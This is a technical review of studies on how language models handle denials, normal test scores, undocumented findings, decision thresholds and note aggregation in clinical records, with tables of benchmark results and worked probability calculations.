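Researchers were studying denials in clinical notes long before they had chatbots. NegEx, a program from 2001, looks for phrases such as "no" and "denies" near the name of a condition. In 2010, i2b2, an American research programme on clinical data, published a set of hospital notes that is still a standard test. Each medical condition in the notes has one of six assertion statuses.

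Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, compared several systems on it. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 1, of GPT-4o and of a Llama 3.1 8B model that they fine-tuned on i2b2 notes. The examples are invented.

| Status | Example | Conditions in the test | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "Increasingly forgetful" | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
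| Absent | "Denies memory problems" | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | "Possible mild cognitive impairment" | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| Hypothetical | "Call if she becomes confused" | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 |
| Conditional | "Confused when she misses her insulin" | 148 | – | – |
| Someone else's | "Mother had dementia" | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, handled explicit denials in hospital notes much better than newer models handled negated quiz questions, so the quiz results probably overstate how often models miss a plain "no" in a chart. GPT-4o had more trouble with possible and hypothetical conditions, and with relatives' conditions, such as the mother's dementia in the invented note.

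Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells software of this kind. Their comparison was also not quite even. The licence for the i2b2 notes forbids sending them to outside services, so the team disguised the medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o. This may have made GPT-4o's task harder. NegEx scored 0.897 on denials, slightly above GPT-4o, but it matched only 1,978 of the 2,594 denied conditions, so its score may exclude about a quarter of them.

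Llama also did worse when the researchers fine-tuned it on whole documents than when they gave it only two sentences on either side of the condition. A tool that reads a full hospital record therefore faces a harder task.

This kind of test covers the first failure but not the second. The model only has to label the status of a condition it is given, so it can label "denies memory problems" as absent every time and still answer yes when someone asks about cognitive concerns in general. The six categories also cover only conditions that the note mentions, not symptoms it leaves out.

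### Does labelling the facts improve the answers?

Many systems give a model only the parts of a record that a retrieval program selects because they seem relevant to the question. The program may drop the words that show whether a condition is present. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, examined what happens when each retrieved fact keeps its assertion status.

The records of the 43 hospital patients in the study yielded 3,943 clinical facts, of which 618 (15.7 percent) were not asserted as present. Most of the 618 were denials (442), followed by possible conditions (94) and past ones (71). A system that discards the labels and treats every fact as present is wrong about nearly one fact in six. The share depends on the notes and on who labels them, and in the i2b2 test set it is 32 percent. Stinard's labels came from a program that used 122 search patterns and agreed with a doctor on 89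 percent of a sample of 189.

Stinard then put 400 questions about the patients to Claude Opus 4.6, supplying different information each time. "Routing" in the table means that a program guesses the type of question from keywords, such as one about current or past conditions, and selects facts to suit.

| What the model received | All 400 questions correct | 110 questions about denials correct |
|---|---|---|
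| The question alone | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Passages from ordinary retrieval | 50.8% | 76.4% |
| Structured facts and passages, no labels | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| The same with assertion and time labels | 46.2% | 89.1% |
| The same with labels and routing | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2% | 85.5% |

Labels alone raised the score on denials by 23 points but lowered the total score, because the model did worse on questions about the order of events and about past conditions. In some answers, for example, it read "history of depression" to mean the depression was over. Adding routing more than made up for the loss. On the 362 questions left after Stinard removed those with known faults, the full system scored 8.8 points higher than ordinary retrieval.

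This gain does not justify using the system to prevent misread denials. On questions about denials, the full system did about as well as ordinary retrieval and worse than giving the model all the notes. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the version that predicts the question type scored 75.5 percent and the version given the correct type scored 81.8 percent, even though both send questions about denials down the same route.

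The study also reports a larger gain of 22 points, but this mostly shows that having a patient's chart helps in answering questions about that patient. Two outside doctors both accepted 23 of 50 answers from the full system, which had the patient's record, and 12 of 50 from the model alone, which did not. For this comparison, the full system was also given the correct type of question.

The scoring of the denial questions was also weak, because it looked for words such as "no", "denies" and "absent" without checking that the answer had the right meaning. A version of the system with no language model replied to almost every question with a stock refusal beginning with "No", and scored 99.1 percent on denials. Labels such as "Absent: pneumonia" encourage a model to use the words that earn a point, so part of the 23-point gain may come from the scoring. Stinard, who built the system and founded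 a company that may use it, also found that 56 percent of the reference answers in an audited sample were defective. The study is good evidence that labels can affect answers, but it does not reliably show how large the effect is.

### Denials lost between programs

A denial can also disappear after a model has read it correctly. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a diagnosis system built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model first sorts a patient's symptoms into those present and those denied. A second program matches each symptom to a standard medical vocabulary by exact wording or similar meaning. A third compares the resulting list with the known symptoms of thousands of diseases.

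Singh found 26 cases in which denied symptoms entered the comparison as positive evidence. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis". "Denied: pain" became "Pain insensitivity", a rare inability to feel pain. "No remarkable family history" became "hereditary fructose intolerance". The matching program looked for the closest term in a vocabulary made up mostly of abnormalities, and a denied finding is worded much like the finding itself.

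A better language model would not have prevented these errors, because Qwen had already marked the symptoms as denied. Hospitals that use a model's output in other software therefore need to check that each step preserves the status of every finding. Searching a model's summaries for the word "dementia" would lose that status in the same way, because the search would also find "no dementia".

### Scores and template lines

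Normal test results such as "Mini-Cog 5/5" and "depression screen 0" contain no negating word like the "denies" in "denies memory problems". To recognise them as normal, the reader has to know the test, its range of scores, which end is good, and the cut-off between normal and abnormal.

| Line in the note | Range | Good end | Usual sign of a problem | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mini-Cog 5/5" | 0 to 5 | High | Below 3 | Normal |
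| "PHQ-2: 0" (a two-question depression screen) | 0 to 6 | Low | 3 or more | Normal |
| "MoCA 24/30" (a longer cognitive test) | 0 to 30 | High | Below 26 | Abnormal by the usual cut-off, normal by the cut-off of 23 that some researchers recommend |

A zero is the best possible result on the PHQ-2 and the worst on the Mini-Cog. "Depression screen 0" doesn't name the test, so the reader has to guess that zero is a good result. Two careful readers could disagree about the MoCA score because they use different cut-offs.

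Programs that look for negating phrases help little with a normal score such as "Mini-Cog 5/5". Stinard's example search patterns are all words or phrases, such as "denies" and "ruled out", and the score contains none of them. One pattern, "screening for", marks the condition that follows as hypothetical, which is sensible for a planned test but ignores the result of a completed one.

A language model can do better, because it was probably trained on many descriptions of common tests. When a large current model raises a false alarm over a well-known test, a failure to learn the scale is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, the model has learned that 5/5 is normal but still treats the test as a sign of concern, since texts that mention the Mini-Cog are usually about dementia. With a small model or an obscure test, the model may not have learned the scale. Writing "normal" next to the score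 would help in that case, but it might do little for a model that treats the mention of the test as a sign of concern.

Template text adds to the difficulty because hospital software often inserts the same lines into every note, including checklists of symptoms the patient does not have. A healthy patient's checklist might include "memory loss: no", "confusion: no" and "wandering: no", and so contain more dementia-related words than a short note about a patient with dementia.

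In Stinard's study, extraction software turned such lines into diagnoses. It recorded a fever from the standard advice to call if the temperature went above 101.5 °F. It also recorded "blood sugar", a laboratory measurement, as a diagnosis, and the heading "Allergies" as a medical condition. Errors of this kind accounted for 11 of the 78 faulty questions in the audit. They came from the automated pipeline that prepared the test, not from Claude's answers, so they show that this mistake can happen but not how often current models make it.

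None of these studies measures how a leading model from 2026 responds when only a score in a note changes from abnormal to normal. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Zeng and Zhang, in which better breathing measurements lowered a small model's risk estimates less than worse measurements raised them.

### When the note is silent

Most possible findings do not appear in a given note. If a yes-or-no question is about what clinicians have recorded, the answer for a missing finding should be "no". But that "no" can mean either that a clinician looked for the problem and did not find it, or that nobody checked. The difference matters because a doctor who later reads "memory problems: absent" may decide not to test.

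In one of Singh's cases, a model filled such a gap for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Qwen listed seven symptoms as denied, including cough, fever and weight loss, but the case report ruled out only one of them. The system scores a disease by adding a point for each expected symptom that is present and subtracting one for each that the patient denies. Unrecorded symptoms count as zero. The six invented denials pushed the score for sarcoidosis below zero and ranked it last, even though Qwen had named it first. When a researcher removed them, the score became positive. After the researcher also added an enlarged spleen, which the scans implied, sarcoidosis moved to first place.

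The obvious remedy is to give the model a third option for findings the record doesn't mention. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, asked GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano to fill in 17 items, including cognitive impairment, from hospital discharge summaries. The models could answer "yes", "no" (for an explicit denial) or "not documented". Murin worded the request in three ways and counted how often the answers differed between wordings.

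| Type of disagreement between prompts | Share of 24,523 disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" against "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" against "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" against "no" | 1.9% |

The models had the most trouble telling a denied finding from one that was not mentioned. Murin measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The larger model, GPT-5.4, was no better overall at the three-way task, with a typical kappa of 0.68 against 0.69 for the small model. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the values rose to 0.91 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for the small model. For cognitive impairment, however, agreement was far higher with GPT-5.4 than with the small model even before the merger.

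For a hospital that only wants to know whether a concern is on record, the most common disagreement, between "no" and "not documented", is harmless because both answers mean that the model found no concern. Disagreements between "yes" and "not documented" are the worrying ones. They make up 94 percent of the disagreements that remain once "no" and "not documented" are merged, which suggests that reading too much into vague or missing information is a bigger problem than turning a "no" into a "yes". But explicit denials were much rarer than unmentioned findings in these summaries, so there were fewer chances to misread one. Murin also measured only whether the three prompts agreed, not whether their answers were correct.

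A user can also tell the model whether to count anything the record does not establish as false or to allow that it may be undetermined. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such instructions, using 120 artificial sets of logical rules. The same rules can lead to different answers depending on how "not" is read, so the researchers specified a reading in the prompt and used logic software to determine the correct answer.

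Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect on three readings but scored 81 percent on the one that allows "undefined" as an answer. It typically identified part of the rules as undefined but then treated that part as false. Three open models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 31 and 74 percent, and each changed its answer in more than half the cases when the researchers changed only the order of the rules.

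DeepSeek-R1 32B, one of the open models, often reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning but did not select it as its answer. When "undefined" was correct, its written reasoning reached that conclusion in 80 percent of cases, but it selected the matching option in only 26 percent. In some of the mismatched cases, the scoring program could not read the answer, and in others the model chose an option that contradicted its own conclusion.

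The perfect scores are an encouraging sign that defining "not documented" in a prompt could work, but the task was less ambiguous than chart review. Answers in the experiment were undefined because rules referred to each other in a circle, not because facts were missing. The models also never had to decide whether a vague sentence in a note counts as documentation.

Missing tests raise a similar problem in dementia care. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. A program predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and language models wrote reports explaining its predictions. Kamalov hid some results, such as brain scans and spinal fluid tests, and checked whether the reports stated that they were missing.

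With a free-form prompt, the open models mentioned a missing test in 48 percent of cases. When the prompt named the missing tests, the figure rose to 88 percent, and the reports cited a hidden test as evidence about one-twentieth as often. The prediction program caused part of the problem by filling the gaps with substitute values before the language models wrote anything. Between 12 and 23 percent of the weight in its explanations went to tests whose results it had not received. However, asking for missing tests led some of the smaller models to report tests as missing when the patient had had all of them.

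## How much evidence produces a yes, in one note and across many

Even when a model reads every line of a note correctly, its answer depends on its decision threshold, the amount of evidence that produces a yes. A model can rank patients well, scoring those who have a concern above those who don't, and still answer yes far too often because its threshold is too low. If one yes is enough to label a patient, the chance of a false alarm grows with every note in the record.

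### Where the threshold should be

Suppose a model gives four invented patients scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55, and only the first two have a recorded concern. The model ranks those two highest, so its AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.65 would flag only those two, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. A yes-or-no prompt hides these scores. The model normally gives whichever answer, "yes" or "no", has the higher internal score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on a scale that may not match real frequencies.

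The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the probability that a patient has the condition, flagging the patient has an average cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and not flagging has an average cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore better when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20 percent. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is just under 5 percent.

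In chart review, p has to be the probability that the notes record a concern, not the probability that the patient has the disease. The difference matters most when the threshold is low. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients are impaired, the average patient is above a 5 percent threshold for disease even with no recorded signs. If a model estimates the probability of disease, a prompt that stresses how terrible it is to miss dementia could therefore justify flagging a woman just for being 78.

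Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models adjust their threshold when a prompt states the costs. They asked four open models from 2024 to rate 768 women's risk of developing diabetes as high or low, using eight facts about each woman, such as age, blood glucose and number of pregnancies. With no costs stated, all four models leaned heavily towards "high".

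| Model | Rated high, among women who developed diabetes | Rated high, among women who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% |

The models' activations contained the information needed for a better decision. The researchers averaged the activations for women who developed diabetes and for women who did not, then classified other women by which average their activations were closer to. This method reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as conventional statistical models on the same data. The result is only limited evidence of understanding, because the eight facts were in the prompt and the activations may do little more than encode them.

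Liu and colleagues then told the models that a miss was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse, in three different wordings. A model that uses this information should move towards "high" as misses become worse and towards "low" as false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did this when the stated ratio rose from 2 to 20. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it. In most of the failures, a higher ratio moved the answers in the same direction whichever error was described as worse. Even the statement that both errors were equally bad moved all four models towards "low".

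These models answered with a single word, so the results may not hold for current models that reason first. The task was also about future risk, for which age is legitimate evidence. Still, the study gives good reason to test the effect of writing "a miss is four times as bad" into a prompt before relying on it to control false alarms. A hospital that can get scores from its model could instead set the cut-off in software, using notes that people have already labelled.

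### Models that say yes too often and models that say no too often

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on real medical records would reveal patients' diagnoses in the notes it generated. GPT-5 judged whether each note disclosed one of six sensitive conditions, including depression, anxiety and HIV, and it gave positive verdicts too readily. A person labelled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. Of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts, 19 were false, and it missed no notes that did disclose a condition.

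Symptoms caused most of the wrong positive verdicts. A symptom such as poor sleep is a finding, unlike a risk factor such as old age, but it isn't enough to diagnose depression. GPT-5 based 18 of its positive verdicts on symptoms alone, and 15 of those were wrong. A reviewer checked all 1,084 such verdicts on the generated notes and changed 890 from positive to negative.

However, the prompt told GPT-5 to count symptoms as positive and to say yes if a reader could "reasonably guess" the diagnosis, and it discouraged the answer "ambiguous". The human annotator answered a stricter question, whether the note describes the patient as having the condition. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the different thresholds rather than from GPT-5 misreading the notes. The false positive rate was only about 7 percent (19 of 268 notes), but a tool that checks many notes for each patient is more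 likely to produce at least one false positive.

In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency, toward answering no. They gave 13 models 448 measurements and other facts from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, then asked whether the data supported a particular diagnosis. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect diagnoses than at accepting correct ones. GPT-4o accepted 50 percent of the correct diagnoses and rejected 85 percent of the incorrect ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 35 percent and rejected 75 percent.

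Here too the threshold was part of the problem. GPT-4o's confidence scores separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to between 0.43 and 0.48 raised the share of correct diagnoses that models accepted by 10 to 15 percentage points. Some of the remaining misses may not be real errors, because the correct answers came from diagnosis codes for the stay, and a coded condition may not show up in the first day's measurements.

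Several differences between the tasks could explain why one produced too many yeses and the others too few, or the reverse:

| Study | What the model read | What a yes meant | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, bare question | Clinicians' notes | "Any cognitive concern" | Yes |
| Ronaghi and colleagues | Generated notes | A reader could guess the diagnosis | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight facts chosen to predict diabetes | High risk of diabetes | Yes |
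| Yu and colleagues | 448 items, most with no special link to the diagnosis | The data support this diagnosis | No |

One possible explanation is the wording of the question, since "any" and "reasonably guess" require less evidence for a yes than "support" does. The input may matter as much. All eight facts in the diabetes records bear on diabetes, so nearly everything the model reads is on the topic of the question. The intensive care records are mostly about other things, and they are numbers, so they seldom contain words related to the disease. A note that mentions a memory test, a mother with dementia and a denial of memory problems is much more like the diabetes records in this respect. No one has varied the wording and the input separately, so both explanations are still guesses.

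How much evidence produces a yes also depends on the model. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of work on dementia, describes an experiment in which Balamurali and Chen gave chatbots transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. About half had Alzheimer's disease. Google's 2023 chatbot Bard labeled 58 or 64 percent of the healthy speakers as having Alzheimer's, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 answered "Unsure" for more than half of the speakers who had the disease. Both models received the same transcripts and questions, so the difference in caution came from the models.

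### A preference for one of the two words

Models may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the subject. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts, having them either choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models rejected the first label more often when answering yes or no. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 37 percent to 63 percent. German and Polish texts showed no consistent pattern.

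Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", but the counts fit a lean towards rejecting the statement, whether by "yes" or "no", at least as well. Braun's evidence is a third version of the question, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", in which "no" means that the clause is valid. All five models said "no" to this version less often than their original choices between the labels implied. GPT-4o had chosen the first label 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times.

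For the question "Is there a cognitive concern?", either lean would reduce false alarms and might not reduce accuracy. GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48 percent and its incorrect rejections by 29 percent, so the original choice between labels may have favoured the first one.

Newer models differ in their lean toward yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on what follows from sentences with "might", "probably" and "must". It measured lean as accuracy on questions whose right answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose right answer is no. A model that always says yes scores 1, and one that always says no scores −1.

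| Model | Lean | Unsupported conclusions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | +0.73 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 | up to 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 | 11% |

The last column is the closer parallel to the error in hospital notes. It covers plainly worded questions that ask about a stronger claim than the evidence supports. For example, the model is told that someone "might" be at a party and has to judge whether they probably will be. A model that answers yes has treated a possibility as a likelihood, much as a model does when it reads a risk factor as a sign of disease.

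Only 9 of the 29 models did better than guessing both on questions with the answer yes and on questions with the answer no. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better in normal use. Some questions also contained confusing negations such as "Does it not follow that...?", which lowered the scores.

Llama 3.1 8B had almost no lean in this test, yet it rated half the women without diabetes as high-risk in the study by Liu and colleagues. A model's general preference for one word is therefore a poor guide to how it will answer a particular medical question. A hospital has to measure the lean on its own question and notes.

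### Early answers and irrelevant text

The experiments described so far gave models all the evidence at once. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 published cases one fact at a time, with about 26 facts per case. After each fact, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three commercial models had marked the point at which the facts ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

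All nine models tested often answered before that point. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1 percent of cases and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 24.6 percent, although the more cautious models also sometimes waited too long or never answered. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause. Models that were still waiting when the evidence became sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86 percent. When the researchers forced the models to wait until that point, the models' accuracy on cases they had answered early rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

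Letting the models reason before each answer made them answer early more often. With reasoning on, each of the seven models that offered it answered early in at least 94 percent of cases. For Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy fell from 72.9 to 36.8 percent. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, in which reasoning reduced false reports of drug use, but their models were given the whole passage. Reasoning may help a model weigh the evidence it has, but also help it justify a diagnosis when there is too little evidence.

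Feng and colleagues also added misleading facts that pointed, weakly or strongly, to a wrong diagnosis. The strong ones lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak ones. Part of this loss is reasonable, because a reader should take a misleading fact seriously while the diagnosis is still open. It is harder to defend the shift that occurred when the misleading fact arrived after the evidence had settled the case.

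Another test is closer to real records, which are full of copied text. The researchers inserted either a repeat of an earlier fact or a medically irrelevant sentence. Neither adds information, so the model's next response should be the same after either one. The responses differed in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Changing the order of the facts changed the final outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases.

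Irrelevant details can also shift risk scores. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients and asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, for each patient's risk of needing hospital care. They started with 15 relevant facts and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. The scores moved away from their starting values, and the first five additions produced the largest shift.

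That first shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because Panda and colleagues measured the size of each change without its direction. Random variation between runs therefore also counts as change, while the starting point has a change of zero by definition. Better evidence is that GPT-4o mini's scores kept drifting under all four prompts tested as the researchers added details. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores clearly drifted under only one prompt. Because the measure ignores direction, the study does not show that extra details make patients look sicker.

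In one explanation, a model counted a driving licence as raising the risk and speaking two languages as lowering it, and gave a medical-sounding reason for each, though the models' explanations may not describe what actually drove their scores. The scores were generally least stable when the models were asked for a causal, numerical contribution from every fact, and most stable when they were asked for an expert's clinical judgement. Requiring a model to account for everything in a note may push it to find meaning in details that have none.

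### One yes among many notes

Tian and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about each note separately, then applied an any-note rule, which labels a patient positive if any note gets a yes. This rule helps find rare remarks, such as a daughter's worry that may appear only once in a year of notes. But each additional note also adds another chance of a false alarm for a healthy patient.

If f is the false positive rate for a single note, the model correctly clears one note with probability 1 − f. If its errors on different notes are independent, it clears all n notes with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that it flags a healthy patient is therefore

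1 − (1 − f)^n

| False positive rate per note | 1 note | 5 notes | 11 notes | 22 notes | 50 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 43% | 68% | 92% |
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 97% |

The formula can also be used to estimate the false positive rate per note from the results for patients. These estimates are not in the paper by Tian and colleagues, but they use its published totals. The 100 patients in the refinement set had 2,228 notes, or about 22 each, and the 100 in the validation set had 1,110, or about 11 each. With the bare question P0, specificity was 0.20 on the refinement set and 0.56 on the validation set. The formula therefore gives a false positive rate per note of about 7 percent for the refinement set and 5 percent for the validation set.

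So the model may have been wrong about only one note in 14 to 20 and still have flagged 80 percent of the healthy patients in one set and 44 percent in the other. Most of the difference in specificity comes from the number of notes per patient, and it need not mean that the model read one set much better. If the error rate had been 7 percent in both sets, specificity on the validation set would have been about 45 percent. The rest of the difference could be chance, given so few patients.

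The calculation assumes that every patient has the average number of notes, that patients with and without concerns have equally many, and that errors are independent. None of these is likely to be exactly true. A patient's age and high blood pressure recur in note after note, and clinicians copy old text into new notes, so a model that makes a mistake once will probably repeat it for the same patient. When errors cluster, some patients get many false alarms and others get none, so the true error rate per note must be higher than the estimate to flag the same number of patients. Unequal numbers of notes have the same effect. The figures of 5 and 7 percent are therefore better read as minimums.

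The true rate of false alarms per note would help identify their cause. These were mostly older patients, so a model that answered yes whenever a note gave an old patient's age would be wrong about far more than 7 percent of notes. If the rate is really as low as 7 percent, the false alarms must depend on something less common, such as a mention of a memory test or a particular combination of risk factors. Counts of yeses per note would give the true rate, but the published results are per patient.

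### Fewer notes also mean fewer cases found

Under the same rule, the model has fewer chances to find a concern in patients who do have one when they have fewer notes. If it misses a share m of these patients when each has 22 notes, it should miss a share of about √m when each has 11. The table compares this prediction with the validation set results for the bare question, the experts' last prompt (XP4) and the software's last prompt (AP2).

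| Prompt | Sensitivity, about 22 notes | Predicted, about 11 notes | Observed, about 11 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| XP4 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| P0 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The prediction is close for AP2 and XP4 but fails for P0. With 33 patients, a sensitivity of 0.91 or higher would occur by chance only about one time in fifty if the true sensitivity were 0.75. One possible explanation is clustering, where some patients' notes mention a concern on nearly every visit. The model would then find the concern as easily in half of those patients' notes as in all of them. The formula therefore gives the largest fall in sensitivity that halving the notes should cause.

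This is another possible explanation for why the software's sensitivity fell from 91 to 62 percent in the version published in 2026, which the research group attributed to a change in prevalence. Unlike prevalence, the number of notes directly affects sensitivity under an any-note rule. Mass General Brigham reports a total of more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, which suggests but does not prove that the new version used the same notes. If it did, and kept the same rule, halving the notes could by itself lower sensitivity from 91 to about 70 percent. With 33 patients, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

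Overfitting, in which a prompt comes to suit the particular patients used to develop it, remains a serious alternative explanation. Sensitivity barely fell for P0, the only prompt not adjusted to the refinement patients, but it fell by 18 points or more for the adjusted prompts. Overfitting would produce this pattern, and the note counts alone do not explain it.

The researchers could test the two explanations without running the model again. They could discard a random half of each refinement patient's notes and apply the any-note rule to the model's existing answers for the rest. If sensitivity fell to roughly the validation level, the number of notes would be the main cause. If it stayed high, overfitting or some other difference between the patients would be more likely.

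### Other ways to combine the answers

A hospital could require a yes on at least two notes before flagging a patient. If we again assume independence and 11 notes per patient, this would cut P0's false alarms on the validation set from 44 to about 11 percent of healthy patients, but sensitivity would fall from 91 to about 67 percent. That is not much worse than XP4's result, and it would come from changing how yeses are counted, with the prompt left as it is. The benefit would be smaller if false alarms cluster in the same patients, and text copied between notes could turn one mistaken yes into two.

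*Natural Language Processing to Detect Cognitive Concerns in Electronic Health Records* (2020) used a majority vote. An older language model labeled long, overlapping sections of each record, and the patient received the most common label. This rule limits the effect of isolated false alarms, but also of isolated true remarks. If the daughter of the invented patient mentioned her mother's repeated questions at only one of 22 visits, the other 21 notes would determine the label.

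Wang and colleagues instead used a second model to check the first one's positive answers. They divided the notes into sections of up to 300 words, and Med42-v2-8B, tuned for high sensitivity, looked for a concern in each. GPT-4o then checked the sections that Med42 had flagged. Their patients had about 38 notes each, so even a small error rate per note could have caused many false alarms. In a hypothetical example with 38 notes per patient, a first model that wrongly flags 5 percent of notes would flag 86 percent of healthy patients. If a second model confirmed only one in ten of those mistakes, the share would fall to 17 percent. The second model cannot recover a concern that the first one missed, and it removes fewer false alarms if both models make the same mistakes, as they might if both associate old age with dementia.

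## Prompts that define what counts as evidence

Besides asking the question, a prompt can tell the model what a cognitive concern is, what counts as evidence of one, and what to answer when the note contains no evidence either way. Researchers have tried several kinds of instruction but usually added more than one at a time, so the effect of a single instruction is rarely clear. The indented instructions below are untested examples for the invented note about the 78-year-old woman.

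### Defining the condition

> A cognitive concern is a decline in memory, attention, language or reasoning that the patient, a relative or a clinician has noticed, or that a test has shown.

Under this definition, the model checks what people have observed instead of judging likelihood. Nobody in the invented note has noticed a decline and the Mini-Cog shows none, so the answer is no.

A user who also wants to know about risk can ask about it separately. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (2024) uses one pair of prompts to ask whether a patient is at risk of a condition and why, and another pair to ask whether the patient has it and what the signs are. The invented patient is at risk of dementia but has no signs of it. With a separate question about risk, the model can report her age and family history there, which may help keep them out of the answer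 about signs.

A prompt can define what counts as evidence and still leave room for guessing. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo listed the types of facility that counted, such as nursing homes and assisted living, and limited the period to the year before admission. But it also asked whether the note "suggests" a stay and asked for the model's "best guess". At the University of Maryland Medical System, the model identified 97 percent of the patients who had lived in a facility and correctly ruled out 98 percent of the others. The researchers sorted its 21 false positives by cause.

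| Cause | False positives | What the prompt lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Independent living or retirement housing | 6 | A clear boundary for "facility" |
| Advice to enter rehabilitation or assisted living in future | 3 | A rule about plans |
| Needs help with daily activities, no facility mentioned | 3 | A rule against inferring a stay |
| Addiction treatment or recovery home | 2 | A clear boundary for "facility" |
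| Other or unclear | 7 | – |

Only three of these errors resemble counting a risk factor as a finding. Eight came from an unclear boundary, which a better definition could fix.

In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026) built a prompt in stages. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to list the heart and breathing symptoms in 93 notes and compared its lists with human annotators' lists. They calculated precision and recall by counting symptoms rather than patients.

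| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| With a list of defined symptoms and an order to leave out denied ones | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| With an order to make no assumptions | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| With separate steps for finding symptoms and coding them | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| With a filter that deletes outputs containing certain words | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For one note, the model given only the task listed hypertension and chronic lung disease as symptoms. With the defined list, it dropped both but reported a fast heartbeat because the patient's heart rate was 90, which is within the normal range. A list of possible findings may lead a model to look for a match for each item.

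### Naming what does not count

> Do not count age, family history, hypertension or any other risk factor. Do not count the fact that someone gave a cognitive test, or a normal result.

An exclusion rule explicitly identifies the mistaken inference. In the invented note, it excludes everything that could support a "yes" answer except the denial, which another rule can cover.

The long-term-care researchers used the errors from Maryland to revise their prompt to specify what did and did not qualify. They then ran the original and revised prompts on 1,067 notes from intensive care patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital. This is a stronger test than most because it compared the prompts on the same notes, which came from a different hospital.

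| Johns Hopkins | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 94% |
| Specificity | 93% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 52% |

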